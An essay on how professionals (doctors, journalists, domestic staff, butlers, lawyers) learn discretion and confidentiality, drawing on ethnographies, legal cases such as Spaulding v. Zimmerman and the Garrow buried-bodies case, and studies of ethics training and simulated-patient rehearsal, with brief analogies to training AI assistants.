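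None of these rules mentions confidentiality, but several could affect discretion. A student who learns that good doctors protect their patients may learn to withhold too much out of kindness, for example by keeping bad news from them. Respect for hierarchy makes it awkward to tell a consultant that others can overhear him. Students who leave feelings to the nurses get little practice in the conversations where patients reveal the most. These are inferences. With about 19 students in each interview group, the quieter ones may have gone along with the rest, and the researchers thought that many of the lessons reflected the local culture.

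Medical educators recognise that seniors may pass on bad lessons as well as good ones. *The hidden curriculum in undergraduate medical education*, a study of 36 students at one British school, lists six processes that earlier researchers had identified. They include loss of idealism, emotional neutralisation and a "change of ethical integrity", as well as learning the less formal parts of good doctoring. Lehmann (2018), in *Hidden Curricula, Ethics, and Professionalism*, a position paper from the American College of Physicians, warns that bad role models directly contradict what students hear in class. The main objection to relying on apprenticeship is that students may admire a careless surgeon as much as a careful one.

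### How reporters learn what to leave out

The classic study of newcomers in journalism, Breed's *Social Control in the Newsroom* (1955), concerns editorial policy, meaning a newspaper's slant on politics, business and labour. Breed drew on his own newspaper experience and on interviews with some 120 journalists, mostly in the north-eastern United States. Papers enforced policy mostly by omitting stories or burying them on an inside page, so he was in effect studying how people learn what not to say, though not how they learn to protect sources. Editors could not openly order a reporter to slant a story, because that would mean admitting to a breach of journalistic ethics.

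Reporters repeatedly told him that nobody had ever explained the policy to them. They said they had picked it up "by osmosis", but their accounts show fairly clearly how they learned it. They read their own paper and imitated it. They saw which passages the editor struck out, and gossiped about the editors over beer. One heard the alarm in his publisher's voice on election night in 1948, when the Democrats seemed to have won both houses of Congress. Another was pursuing a story about a coming strike until his boss "said something about it". He took the hint, and the paper covered it less. A third wrote a series about hotels that discriminated against Jews, but his boss didn't like it and it never appeared.

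Punishments were mild. One editor had fired two men in 12 years, and editors who changed a story for policy reasons would blame a lack of time or space. Breed thought reporters conformed partly from fear, but also because they were ambitious, enjoyed the work and felt grateful to the older colleagues who had helped them. Beginners wrote about minor accidents, meetings and the weather, where policy hardly arose. By the time they covered anything sensitive, they had usually absorbed the policy. This is close to Lave and Wenger's account, except that what the reporters learned often conflicted with the ethics of their trade.

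It is harder to say how deeply they had absorbed it. Of 72 reporters and other staff who gave their views, 42 were more liberal than their paper: 34 of the 46 who were under 35, but only 8 of the 26 who were older. Breed suggested that the older men had "mellowed", but the dissenters may instead have left for other jobs, or people who grew up in the Depression may have been more liberal from the start. Interviews at a single point in time cannot separate these explanations.

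Fieldwork is much better at showing how a norm passes from one person to another than at measuring how much each influence matters. A researcher can follow a hint from the publisher to the reporter to the printed page. But the influences are hard to separate, because a newcomer hears the gossip, reads the edits, admires the veterans and wants a promotion all in the same month. Breed judged respect for superiors to be the most important influence, because it varied most between papers, and papers without it had low morale and more hostility to policy. Those papers may also have paid badly or hired different people. Isolating the effect of respect would require comparing newcomers who differed in little else, which newsrooms rarely make possible. If Polanyi was right about tacit knowledge, reporters may not know which cues they relied on.

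Warren Breed's "Social Control in the Newsroom" found that reporters' praise and promotions came from colleagues and superiors, although their clients were supposedly the readers. This is his most useful finding for other occupations. A medical student is in a similar position, because the consultant writes her assessment and the patient usually doesn't. Developers can likewise teach an AI assistant unintended lessons through what they reward.

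### Sources and off-the-record talk

In *Writing News and Telling Stories*, Darnton (1975) describes how he learned to deal with sources. Before he became a historian, he spent the summer of 1959 as a reporter at the police headquarters in Newark, New Jersey. While the veteran reporters played poker, he fetched the police's summary reports and read them aloud, and the veterans told him which ones were stories. Once he found a spectacular case and took it straight to the homicide squad. The detective was disgusted that Darnton had not noticed the letter "B" after the names of the victim and the suspect, which meant that both were black and the case was therefore "no story". Darnton was being taught racial prejudice by the same people, and in the same way, as he was being taught news judgement.

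Four of these veterans drank and played cards with the police, had come to see crime as the police did, and never wrote about police brutality. The police probably saw this as admirable discretion, but it was over-withholding to a reader who had been beaten in a cell. Darnton explains that reporters slip into it because someone who covers one institution every day has to face the same people the morning after a story appears, and those people can make the next story much harder to get. He also admits that he and some of his colleagues invented quotations from bereaved parents.

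He was recalling his time at two newspapers a decade later, and he says he never got beyond the beginner's stage. Training has also changed, and reporters now learn through degree courses, textbooks and internships as well as on the job (Cotter, 2012, *The ways reporters learn to report and editors learn to edit*).

Some of what junior reporters learn about sources is easy to state. In The Spinoff's *What does off the record actually mean*, Soper, a senior New Zealand political reporter, says he tells junior staff to be very careful never to breach an off-the-record agreement. But he also thinks most politicians who go for a drink with a journalist can reasonably expect the conversation to be off the record. In that case there may be no agreement, and the junior has to tell from the occasion what the politician expects.

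*Understanding the Off-The-Record as a Social Practice* (Hubé, 2017) compares how Germany and France handle off-the-record information. In Germany, an association of political journalists, the Bundespressekonferenz, runs the press conferences that government spokesmen attend. Its bylaws sort information into three classes. Journalists may use the first freely and the second without identifying the source, while the third, *unter drei*, is confidential. The speaker chooses the class, and anything unclassified is free to use. A journalist who breaks the rules risks being excluded by other journalists and losing both access and their good opinion.

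French journalists have few such rules. A politician who tells them something "in complete confidence" often knows that they will publish it, and may want them to, as long as he can deny having said it. A newcomer who takes the words literally will withhold too much. After such a conversation, reporters often meet to agree on what they heard and whether they can use it, which lets the newcomer learn how the others interpret it. They also tell stories about colleagues who slipped up. The politician usually gets over his anger, and the reporter faces few lasting consequences.

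German journalists seem to keep the rules very well. The archives of the Berliner Presse Club, another place where journalists and politicians meet, contain only four disputed cases in 55 years, though many more leaks may have gone unrecorded. According to Hubé, the old rules also survived the government's move from Bonn to Berlin in 1999, when hundreds of new journalists arrived and newspapers began to compete more openly. Relations were tense for several years after the move.

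Besides learning the rules from those who already followed them, the newcomers may have had little to gain by breaking them. German papers depended heavily on subscriptions, so a scoop sold few extra copies, and the papers that had opened special Berlin sections soon closed them. German journalists have also written down much of what French journalists leave to experience, so at least part of this tradition is tacit knowledge of the kind that Nyiri thought people could put into words.

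### Being present without seeming to listen

The sociologist Judith Rollins learned to stay silent as a domestic worker by doing the job herself. For *Between women* (Rollins, 1985), she conducted forty in-depth interviews and worked for ten employers in and around Boston. On her first day at a large house in West Newton, she was cleaning the kitchen with her employer when the employer's sixteen-year-old son came in to make a sandwich. Mother and son talked about where he had been the night before and how angry his father was, as if nobody else were in the room. Then the boy asked whether cats took vitamins, and his mother said she didn't think so. Rollins knew that cat vitamins existed but said nothing, because she felt they expected her to stay silent.

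The family taught her this within hours by talking as if she were absent, so she did not need a manual like the 1901 *Rules*. The silence also went far beyond confidentiality, since cat vitamins are not a private matter. Her answer would have been harmless, but it would have reminded the family that she had heard everything else.

Butler schools try to teach this sort of presence deliberately. In a job description, Butlersguild asks for someone "friendly not familiar" and "invisible and available". For *Behind the scenes of butling*, the journalist Imogen West-Knights spent two days at the International Butler Academy in the Netherlands, where twenty students had each paid €12,750 for an eight-week course. They served every meal to the school's head, who told her that he was playing a sour, unpredictable employer so that they would learn to handle such behaviour calmly. Every student started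 with 1,000 points and could gain or lose them at any time, and an intern told her that "all of us" were watching.

The school strongly emphasizes anticipating what an employer wants. Its general manager said a good butler can almost read the employer's mind. For one assignment, students invent the family they would most like to work for, because butlers can more easily predict an employer whose interests they share. In *Class Acts* (2007), the sociologist Rachel Sherman, who worked in two luxury hotels, describes staff who learned to notice guests' preferences and meet them before anyone asked. This requires close attention to private habits, so workers have to learn tact as they learn to observe. For example, a butler who notices that his employer's hands shake in the morning can fill the coffee cup only halfway, but he should not explain why.

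Anticipation is easier to assess than discretion. At the evening debrief, staff listed mistakes such as wearing black gloves to lay cutlery, standing idle at breakfast and leaving steak knives outside their box. Instructors can see these immediately, but they cannot tell in eight weeks whether a graduate will gossip about a divorce ten years later. West-Knights did see one small success when she whispered to a student in her sixties that the head seemed scary, and the woman smiled discreetly and pursed her lips. The manager thought perhaps two of the group would be ready for the most demanding households when they graduated. Others might start in a hotel, on a cruise ship or as a footman, which again means beginning with less sensitive work.

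### Silence and dependence

A butler's employer can rely on contracts as well as training. Carey (2024), in *Billionaires Are Still Hiring Butlers. This Is What It's Like*, a summary of reporting by Will Coldwell in *The Economist*, describes non-disclosure agreements, in which staff promise not to reveal what they learn at work, as standard. Employers may want secrecy even before they hire anyone, and one candidate recalled an interview with somebody behind a screen. A non-disclosure agreement gives household staff a written duty of confidentiality, which few of them had before, but it does little to teach them discretion, such as how to judge whether to mention to an employer that her daughter has been crying.

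The contract also gives more power to the employer, who already had much more than the butler. A recruiter told *The Economist* that a butler can lose the job because the employer's wife didn't like her eggs, and that there is no protection because "You can't sue a billionaire." A butler who says nothing may therefore have excellent judgement or may simply be afraid, and an observer in the dining room couldn't tell which. The same is true of the medical student who doesn't correct her consultant.

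Most scholars of domestic work emphasise workers' dependence on their employers. They think a warm relationship with an employer is often a means of control, because it obliges the worker to respond to small kindnesses with deference, gratitude and extra hours. A minority think closeness can give workers some power. Both could be true in the same house, since a housekeeper who has worked for a family for twenty years may be hard to replace and still have nowhere else to go.

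Once the danger is gone, people who are skilled at discretion should behave differently from those who were only afraid. A housekeeper who kept her employer's secrets only out of fear has no reason to keep them after she retires on a secure pension. One with good judgement would still keep most of them, though she might also speak up about something she should have reported years earlier. Researchers could learn a lot from interviewing such retirees, but non-disclosure agreements may bind them long after they leave. Even at the butler academy, West-Knights could not interview a group of students who had come from Oman to improve their service, because their employer had forbidden it.

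## Teaching by cases and the experiments that test it

Apprentices learn from whatever situations happen to come up during their training. A trainee lawyer could spend years working beside an excellent senior lawyer without a client ever telling them where he hid a murder victim's body. Law schools address this by having every student argue about the same few hard cases. Christopher Columbus Langdell introduced the method at Harvard in 1870, and American law schools still rely on it heavily.

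Students prepare by reading a judge's opinion and picking out the facts that mattered, the ruling, and the reason that connects them. In class, the teacher changes one fact and asks whether the ruling would still stand. If it would, the fact was incidental; otherwise, the student has found a limit to the reason and must restate it more precisely. Then the teacher changes another fact. Two cases about lawyers who kept secrets, both standard in American legal ethics courses, show how this works.

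### Spaulding's aneurysm

In August 1956, two cars collided at a country crossroads in Minnesota. David Spaulding, a twenty-year-old passenger, suffered a crushed chest and a concussion, and his father sued on his behalf. John Zimmerman, who was nineteen, was driving the car Spaulding was in, and Spaulding worked for the Zimmermans' road-building business. Zimmerman's insurer chose his lawyer.

Before the trial, a neurologist examined Spaulding for the defence and reported that he had an aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that might burst and kill him. Spaulding's own doctors had missed it. The defence lawyers didn't tell Spaulding's side, which settled for $6,500 in March 1957. Nearly two years later, a check-up for the army reserve revealed the aneurysm. A surgeon repaired it, but Spaulding suffered severe and permanent loss of speech, probably because of the treatment.

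In *Spaulding v. Zimmerman* (1962), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's decision to set the settlement aside, but for a narrow reason. Spaulding was legally a minor, so a court had to approve his settlement. While the two sides were negotiating, they were opponents, and the defence owed him no information. Once they had agreed, they were in effect asking a judge for approval together, and the defence lawyers let the judge give it without knowing about the worst injury. A student might guess that the ruling rested on a duty to warn someone whose life is in danger, but the justices remarked that perhaps no rule of ethics or law had required the lawyers to tell anyone.

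Cramton and Knowles (1998), in *Professional Secrecy and Its Exceptions*, supply the material for several altered versions:

- Make Spaulding sixteen days older. He would have been an adult when the court approved the settlement, so it would have stood, and he could only have tried suing his own doctor and lawyer.
- Suppose that his lawyer, who was new to the profession, had asked for the neurologist's report. The rules of procedure would have obliged the defence to hand it over.
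- Suppose that a defence lawyer had told him he had no other injuries. Spaulding could then have argued fraud, which failed because the lawyers had said nothing false.
- Suppose that the lawyers had asked their clients. With the clients' consent, they could have told Spaulding at once.

The last change is the most useful for teaching discretion. Cramton and Knowles, who interviewed survivors and lawyers forty years later, report that nobody told Zimmerman or the other individual defendants about the aneurysm. The lawyers probably decided by themselves to stay silent. The Zimmermans might well have wanted to warn a young man who worked for them, especially since everyone seems to have assumed that the insurers would pay. A lawyer who learns something dreadful can often consult the person whose secret it is, but students who read only the opinion may not think of doing so. The opinion quotes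 the trial judge's statement that the "defendants and their agents" knew of the aneurysm and doesn't mention whether the lawyers consulted their clients.

### The Lake Pleasant case

In the summer of 1973, Robert Garrow was accused of murdering a teenage boy in the mountains of upstate New York. He told his lawyers, Frank Armani and Francis Belge, that he had killed other people too, and he told them where he had left the bodies of two young women, Alicia Hauck and Susan Petz. The lawyers found and photographed the bodies and told nobody. They tried to use the locations to bargain for a plea deal, but the prosecutors refused.

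Armani recounts the next few months in *The Buried Bodies Case* (Lerman, Armani and colleagues, 2007). He did not know that the lawyers' code of ethics existed, so he relied on the oath he had sworn, which included a promise to keep clients' secrets. To check his view, he asked a judge he knew about a lawyer whose client "tells him different things", pretending that he had a bet on the answer. The judge thought the answer too obvious to discuss. When Hauck's father, who worked at the courthouse, came to the office, Armani slipped out of the back door because he could not trust himself to stay silent.

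At the trial in Lake Pleasant in June 1974, Garrow described the other murders to support his insanity plea, and the public learned that his lawyers had known. A grand jury indicted Belge under two health laws, one requiring a decent burial and the other requiring people to report a death that no doctor had attended. The Onondaga County Court dismissed the charges in *People v. Belge* (1975). The judge reasoned that a lawyer cannot defend a client who is afraid to tell him everything, and that Garrow's right not to incriminate himself would be worthless if the state could get the same facts from his lawyer. The New York Appellate Division affirmed the dismissal on the ground of attorney-client privilege (*People v. Belge*, 1975).

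This reason also has limits. The Onondaga County Court judge regarded the health laws as trivial beside a constitutional right, but admitted that a charge of obstructing justice would have been much harder to decide. Teachers soon raised another variation, in which the girls were still alive. Armani took it seriously. He said the main reason for the search was that Petz might still be alive, since Garrow was known to tie up a victim and leave her with food. The variation also helped to change the rule. According to Thomas Morgan, a law professor who took part in the same discussion, the case contributed to the exception that now lets lawyers speak to prevent death or serious injury.

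In *Lawyers and Confidentiality*, Fischel (1998) gives a harsher variation, in which a lawyer has information that would save an innocent person from a death sentence. Under the rules as Fischel described them, the lawyer had to stay silent even if speaking would not implicate the client. Another variation arose when Garrow later escaped from prison. The police found a list in his cell with both lawyers' names on it. Armani, who also suspected that Garrow had been stalking his daughter, told the police that if Garrow had a radio, he would hide nearby until they gave up the search. The police found Garrow and shot him dead after he opened fire. Armani said that his family's safety came first.

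The two cases look alike because lawyers in both kept quiet about something terrible, and no court punished them for it. They differ in nearly everything else:

| Feature | Spaulding | Lake Pleasant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of silence | A living man might die | Two families did not know what had happened to their daughters |
| Source of the information | A doctor's examination of the opponent | The client's confession |
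| Cost of disclosure to the client | A larger payment, probably by the insurer | Evidence of further murders |
| What the client knew | Nothing about the aneurysm | Everything |

Changing one row at a time shows how much each matters. If Petz had been alive, Garrow would still have had a right not to incriminate himself, but few people would defend his lawyers' silence. If the neurologist had found a harmless old scar instead of an aneurysm, few would have objected to the defence keeping quiet. The most important moral consideration is therefore whether disclosure could prevent a death. The second row also matters, because Spaulding had a claim to the information partly because it was about his own body.

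The table leaves out his age, although the Minnesota ruling depended on it. A student who memorised the ruling would know when a court may reopen a minor's settlement, but one who had worked through the variations would also know why so many readers find the ruling disturbing. A law teacher writing on the blog Indisputably noticed that the framing of the course also mattered after moving *Spaulding* from dispute resolution to ethics. Negotiation students are presumably quicker to see an opponent's ignorance as an advantage than students who have come to discuss duties.

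### Casuistry

The theory behind this way of teaching, casuistry, is much older than American law schools. It is moral reasoning that starts from particular cases instead of deducing answers from general principles. Blaise Pascal mocked Jesuit casuists in the 1650s for finding an excuse for almost any sin, and casuistry's reputation never fully recovered. The bioethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin defended it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). In the 1970s, both had worked with an American commission on the ethics of medical research, whose members often agreed about what researchers should do while disagreeing about why.

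In Jonsen and Toulmin's account, the casuist begins with a paradigm, a case so clear that nearly everyone judges it alike. The same judgement applies to a new case to the extent that it resembles the paradigm, and the casuist looks for circumstances that weaken the resemblance. The less the new case resembles any paradigm, the less confident the casuist should be in the conclusion. Casuists also use general maxims such as "warn people who are in danger", but people learn what these mean by seeing where they apply.

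Medical ethics teachers use published cases in the same way. "Please Don't Tell!", published in the *Hastings Center Report* in 1991, describes Carlos, a young man with HIV who is recovering from gunshot wounds. Public insurance will not pay for a nurse to dress his wound at home because his sister Consuela lives with him and is willing to do it. Carlos agrees but insists that she must not learn about the HIV, because he fears that his father would then find out that he is gay. The doctor has to decide whether to tell Consuela.

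The case only weakly resembles *Tarasoff*, an obvious paradigm for warning someone. Carlos doesn't intend to harm anyone, and the doctor can make infection very unlikely by teaching Consuela to wear gloves and handle the dressings safely. The philosopher Leonard Fleck, commenting on the case, thought that this made disclosure unjustified. The physician Marcia Angell gave more weight to Consuela's position. The health system was using her as an unpaid nurse, and people who do a nurse's work have a claim to the information they need for it. If Carlos's friend had asked about his health at the hospital door, the friend would have had no such claim. If Consuela had an open cut on her hand and refused to wear gloves, the case would be closer to *Tarasoff*.

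The method depends heavily on who chooses the paradigm cases. The employers who bought the 1901 *Rules* for servants might have treated a maid who reported a beating as an obvious example of disloyalty, then reasoned carefully from there. Teachers can reduce this danger by including cases that embarrass their own profession, as *Spaulding* does for lawyers. Pascal's complaint is harder to answer, because a student who learns to distinguish cases well can also use that skill to excuse whatever he already wants to do.

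The writer of a case also does some of the student's work in advance, such as noticing that Consuela will handle the dressings. A doctor on a busy ward may not ask who lives at home. Detailed cases can help with this. The Embassy of Good Science's *Case-based ethics instruction* summarises an experiment in which researchers varied how clearly a case described its social setting and its characters' goals. When the setting was described clearly, learners understood the case better and made more ethical decisions.

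### Comparing cases

Experiments on negotiation suggest that a class that studies *Spaulding* and Lake Pleasant without comparing them would lose much of the benefit. In *Learning and Transfer*, Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003) ran three studies to test whether comparing examples, which they call analogical encoding, helps people new to negotiating extract a principle and use it somewhere new. The idea is that someone who reads a single story about a shipping contract mostly remembers the ships, but having to state what it shares with a story about two quarrelling siblings makes the reader set aside the details of both and find the principle.

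In the first study, learners who compared cases did better than people who had studied no cases. In the second, everyone studied the same two cases, and only the method of study differed. Learners who compared the cases did markedly better than those who studied them one at a time. In the third, learners went on to negotiate face to face, and the more help they had received with the comparison, the more often they used the strategy. In an earlier experiment by the same three researchers, published in 1999, management students who had compared two cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in a negotiation as students who had read the same cases separately.

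Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (2003), in *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams*, found the same advantage when people trained in teams. Teams that analysed the two cases separately had read and discussed good examples, as students do in many classrooms, but they did no better than teams with no training.

These experiments are stronger evidence than most research on teaching, because the groups saw identical material and the researchers measured what people did in a new situation. But negotiation differs from discretion in two ways. A negotiator who uses a clever strategy gets a better deal, while a doctor who withholds an interesting story usually gets nothing for it. Negotiators also know that they are negotiating, but people often have to exercise discretion in conversations that don't obviously raise an ethical problem.

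Some evidence suggests that the difference matters. In her doctoral thesis, *Promoting the transfer of domain principle knowledge through brief example training*, Rattley tested several short forms of training with examples on both negotiation and awareness of ethical issues. Several worked for negotiation, including some that did not use comparison, but she found only limited support for ethical awareness. A few minutes with two well-chosen cases may be enough to teach a bargaining strategy but not to make someone notice that a friendly question is meant to draw out a secret. The same doubt applies to the precedents that developers give a language model to reason from.

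### What ethics courses change

Researchers have evaluated hundreds of ethics courses, and several groups have combined the results by meta-analysis, which puts the findings of many studies on a common scale. The usual scale is

*d* = (average score with training − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

A *d* of 0 means training made no difference. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.37 means the average trained person scores higher than about 64 per cent of untrained people, instead of 50 per cent.

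*A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* (Waples, Antes and colleagues, 2009) combined 25 evaluations and found that the courses had minimal impact on students' perceptions, behaviour or awareness of ethical issues. The same group's analysis of 26 ethics programmes in the sciences was a little more encouraging. The overall effect was modest, but courses did better if they were interactive, used cases and were taught as separate seminars instead of being added to other classes. *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* (Watts and colleagues, 2017) added newer studies, bringing the total to 66 studies and about 10,000 trainees, and concluded that courses for scientists had become considerably more effective since 2000.

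Mulhearn, Steele and colleagues, in *Review of Instructional Approaches in Ethics Education*, grouped 330 programmes by teaching method and found two common approaches considerably less effective than others: general discussion (*d* = 0.31) and teaching people to follow norms (*d* = 0.37). A class on *Spaulding* can easily turn into general discussion if students only say whether they would have told him. The teacher has to keep changing the facts to prevent this.

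*Effective strategies for research integrity training* (2021) analysed 75 effect sizes from 30 studies and, unlike most earlier reviews, separated different kinds of learning. Familiarity with ethical codes improved only people's knowledge, which is consistent with the example of Armani, who kept his client's secrets without having read the code. Learning by doing was more effective than classic case discussion. This partly conflicts with the earlier praise for cases, but the earlier analysis grouped "case-based and interactive" courses together, so some of the benefit may have come from the interaction.

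A meta-analysis cannot correct for weak designs in the studies it combines. For *Effectiveness of medical ethics education*, Moreira, Teixeira and colleagues (2021) searched for quantitative evaluations of medical ethics teaching and found 26 that either used a comparison group or tested students before and after the course. A before-and-after test cannot separate the effect of the course from everything else that happened to the students that term. Even careful trials often measure only reasoning. In *Building research capacity in Botswana*, Barchi, Kasimatis-Singleton and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned university staff and members of ethics committees to different kinds of online practice after the same seminars. They studied how well such training prepares people to apply ethical reasoning, which does not show what those people later do.

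### From reasoning to conduct

One experiment did track students' behavior outside the classroom. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video, and attended a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students, dating from before and after the class.

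Among students who had studied meat, the share of purchases of about five dollars or more that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while in the charity group it stayed at 52 per cent. In the meat group, 43 per cent agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. A single class on an ethical question can therefore change what people do as well as what they say, at least for a while. The researchers could not tell whether the article, the video or the discussion was responsible, and the class taught an argument, not a set of compared cases. Buying lunch is also an easy test of conduct. The student can see the options, has time to think, and can choose a vegetarian dish without offending anyone, whereas a junior doctor telling a funny story about a patient has none of these advantages.

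Other attempts to change conduct have gone less well. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* reports that a technique meant to discourage dubious research habits failed, and there were signs that it encouraged participants to rationalise them. The paper also cites evidence that ethics training can make people overconfident in their ability to handle ethical problems. Overconfidence would be particularly harmful to discretion, because someone sure of her judgement is less likely to ask a colleague before speaking.

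Hardly any of this research measures confidentiality. The courses mostly cover research misconduct or business, and the studies typically measure scores on a written test. *Effects of counseling professional ethics principles on midwifery professional codes of ethics* describes one exception, a study by Khaje Mozaffari and colleagues (2017) of medical students presenting patients at morning meetings. The students attended a 12-hour workshop, and ethics professors took part in the meetings for three months. Afterwards, students met several standards, including protecting privacy and leaving out identifying details, in more than 75 per cent of cases.

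This at least records what students said about real patients. But a percentage measured only after the training does not show how much the training changed, and students are likely to be careful at a meeting where they expect someone to check. The study also looked only for facts students should have left out. A student could have met the standard on identifying details by leaving out a patient's occupation even when it explained the illness. A better trial would randomly assign some trainees to compare confidentiality cases, observe all the trainees months later when they did not expect it, and count both the leaks and the facts they wrongly withheld.

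## Rehearsal and supervised practice

Medical schools have used standardised patients since the 1960s to test what a multiple-choice exam can't, such as whether a student will give anything away when a mother asks what her daughter has just said. These are usually actors who learn a set case, play it the same way for every trainee and score the conversation afterwards. Tutors can compare students fairly because they all face the same case, whereas on a real ward one student may meet a chatty teenager and another a silent one. A student who says the wrong thing to an actor also harms nobody. Trainee therapists rehearse too, mostly with each other, and then see real clients while a supervisor reviews their work.

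### A teenager asks what her parents will hear

*Adolescent-Parent Dyad and Adolescent Eating Disorders* (Gao, Plansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a rehearsal that about 1,560 students at one Florida medical school have done since 2012. The student first reads a note on the consulting room door. It explains that the patient's periods have stopped and that the student, acting as her family doctor, has 25 minutes to interview her and suggest three possible diagnoses. The student then meets the patient, a girl in a baggy sweatshirt played by an actor in her early twenties, and a well-dressed mother who keeps answering for the girl.

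The student needs to speak to the girl alone, but the mother has instructions to resist until the student builds some rapport or answers her questions in words she can follow. Some students argue with her until little time remains, and a few are rude.

Suppose the mother leaves and the girl asks what the student will tell her parents. The student can reply that what she says will stay private unless she or someone else is in serious danger, and that in that case the student would talk to her first about how to tell her mother. The girl can then decide how much to say. This reply is better than "It depends," which is true but may end the conversation. It is also better than "Nothing." Teenagers are more likely to say they would return to a doctor who promises complete secrecy than to one who mentions exceptions, but the student would have to break that promise if the girl then said she was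 planning to kill herself.

The girl admits to the student that she has been throwing away her lunch. Her mother comes back and asks what they talked about. If the student answers, "I can't tell you what she said about food," the mother learns that they talked about food. The student could instead say that they discussed the girl's health in general and that some blood tests would be sensible, then ask the girl whether she wants to add anything.

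Afterwards, the tutor and the actors fill in feedback forms. In 2023–24, the actors advised ten of the 118 students to work on when and how they asked the mother to leave, and praised ten others for doing it well. Tutors also discussed how students had explained confidentiality. However, the actors rated students on partnership, empathy, apology, respect, legitimisation (treating the patient's feelings as understandable) and support, so a student who warmly promised the girl total secrecy could have done very well on all six.

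Many students never looked at the actors' comments, partly because the website made them hard to open, and so lost much of the benefit. The quality of the comments also matters. *Specific feedback makes medical students better communicators* compared two versions of a course that used largely the same trainers but handled feedback differently, and found that students given specific feedback communicated better.

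Other schools change who plays the patient or who else is in the room. *'I wouldn't get that feedback from anywhere else'* describes a programme in which high school students play the patients and give feedback on how the trainees came across. Hudson, Hecht and colleagues (2023), in *Adolescent Interview With a Medical Interpreter*, added an interpreter to a case for 89 trainee paediatricians. A teenager who doesn't speak English has to trust both the doctor and the interpreter with her secret, so the doctor has to reassure her about both.

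### Does rehearsal change what doctors do?

The best trial of such training that measured confidentiality separately took place in Melbourne. Sanci, Coffey and colleagues (2000), in *Evaluation of the effectiveness of an educational intervention for general practitioners*, grouped 108 family doctors by location into eight classes and randomly chose which classes would take a course on teenage patients. The course had six weekly sessions of two and a half hours and a refresher six weeks later, and included role-play with teenage actors, demonstration videos and some law and ethics.

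Each doctor interviewed a drama student playing a depressed fifteen-year-old, once before the course and again about three months after the refresher. The actors, who didn't know which doctors had taken the course, rated how well each doctor discussed confidentiality. The trained doctors improved significantly more than the others. Six months later, their confidentiality rating had slipped, though it was still above its starting level, while their general interviewing skill, which independent observers rated from video, had improved further. Perhaps doctors easily drop the explanation of confidentiality because a teenager who never hears it doesn't know to complain.

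These results probably overstate how well the method works. More than 2,400 doctors were invited and only 139 agreed to take part, so the volunteers were unusually keen. The course also combined role-play with several other kinds of teaching, and the trial can't separate their effects. *Sustainability of change with quality general practitioner education in adolescent health* (Sanci, Coffey and colleagues, 2005) reports a five-year follow-up of the trained doctors, but it used a postal survey of their knowledge, attitudes and confidence, which cannot show whether they still explained confidentiality to patients.

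Some evidence suggests that practice during medical school has a lasting effect. *Skills for Interviewing Adolescent Patients* (2016) tested 52 newly qualified doctors in Halifax, Canada, with actors playing a fourteen-year-old and her mother. As students, 23 of them had practised with at least one actor playing a teenager and received feedback. The "teenager" gave these doctors an average of 40.8 points out of 58, compared with 32.4 for the rest. The difference, a *d* of 0.96, means that the average doctor with this practice did better than about 83 per cent of those without it. But the practice was not randomly assigned, and medical schools that hire actors may also teach interviewing better in other ways. The doctors still had room to improve in discussing confidentiality and in separating the girl from her mother.

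Both studies tested doctors with actors, and doctors who know they are being tested have good reason to remember to explain confidentiality. *Simulated patient training to improve youth engagement in HIV care in Kenya* (Kohler, Mugo and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that looked at real patients instead. The trial provided training to 139 staff at 24 HIV clinics, in an order chosen at random. Over two days, each person interviewed seven actors and joined a group discussion of a video of one of their interviews. The cases drew on interviews with young people who had HIV, according to the trial's protocol, *Simulated patient encounters to improve adolescent retention in HIV care in Kenya*. The first case was an easy patient who had already told his family, and in a later case the patient came with an older sibling.

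The staff's skills improved, but their patients were no more likely to come back. At clinics that had already had the training, 74 per cent of young patients returned within three months of a first visit, compared with 75 per cent at clinics that had not yet had it. After statistical adjustment, the results were compatible with anything from a 12 per cent fall in the return rate to a 2 per cent rise. The training covered communication generally, so this is only indirect evidence about confidentiality. The training also reached only about six people per clinic, and nearly half of them had left within nine months, so a patient could easily have met nobody who had taken it.

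Martínez-Arce, Bermejo-Cantarero and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Simulation Program for the Training of Health Profession Residents in Confidentiality*, put 49 new hospital staff in Spain through simulated conflicts over patients' information, each followed by a group discussion. A fifth of them had already photographed clinical data without permission in their first weeks at work. After the course, 86 per cent said they would change how they shared such data, and a fifth said they had deleted a photo. However, they answered within minutes of finishing, there was no comparison group, and people who intend to change may not do so.

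The trainees had also signed a promise not to tell later groups what happened in the scenarios. Checking whether later groups already knew would have tested discretion better than the questionnaire did. No one outside the room cares about an actor's invented secrets, so a rehearsal can test how a trainee handles a conversation but not whether she repeats it later. The same limitation applies when developers rehearse AI assistants with invented users.

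### Role-play in therapy training

Trainee therapists often practise in groups of three, in which one plays the therapist, one plays the client and one watches, and then they swap roles. A trainee might take a phone call from a client's husband, who says he only wants to know whether his wife turned up. The student playing the husband learns how much he can infer from a pause, which a lecture could hardly teach.

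This costs almost nothing, and every student gets a turn at being refused. But classmates know what the exercise is about and may give up after one polite refusal, while a real husband might cry, shout or ring again the next day. An experienced tutor can play the husband instead, or tell the student playing him to keep pushing.

Students who run out of invented problems in role-play often use their own. A trainee playing a client with an alcoholic father may really have one, and the other two students in the exercise then have a classmate's secret to keep. Tutors therefore need to agree confidentiality rules with the group beforehand. Real disclosures also make role-play a more realistic test of discretion than a case played by an actor, because the students can leak what they hear.

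Neither kind of rehearsal is enough by itself. *Peer role-play and standardised patients in communication training* cites several studies in which trainees needed further help, such as continuous clinical supervision, to apply their new skills at work.

### Demonstrating, coaching and withdrawing help

In 1989, Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman proposed a theory of how to give such help, which they called cognitive apprenticeship. AFT's *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, a later version for American schoolteachers, explains how it differs from ordinary apprenticeship. An apprentice tailor can watch the master cut the cloth, but a student can't see how an expert makes sense of a difficult page, so the expert has to think aloud.

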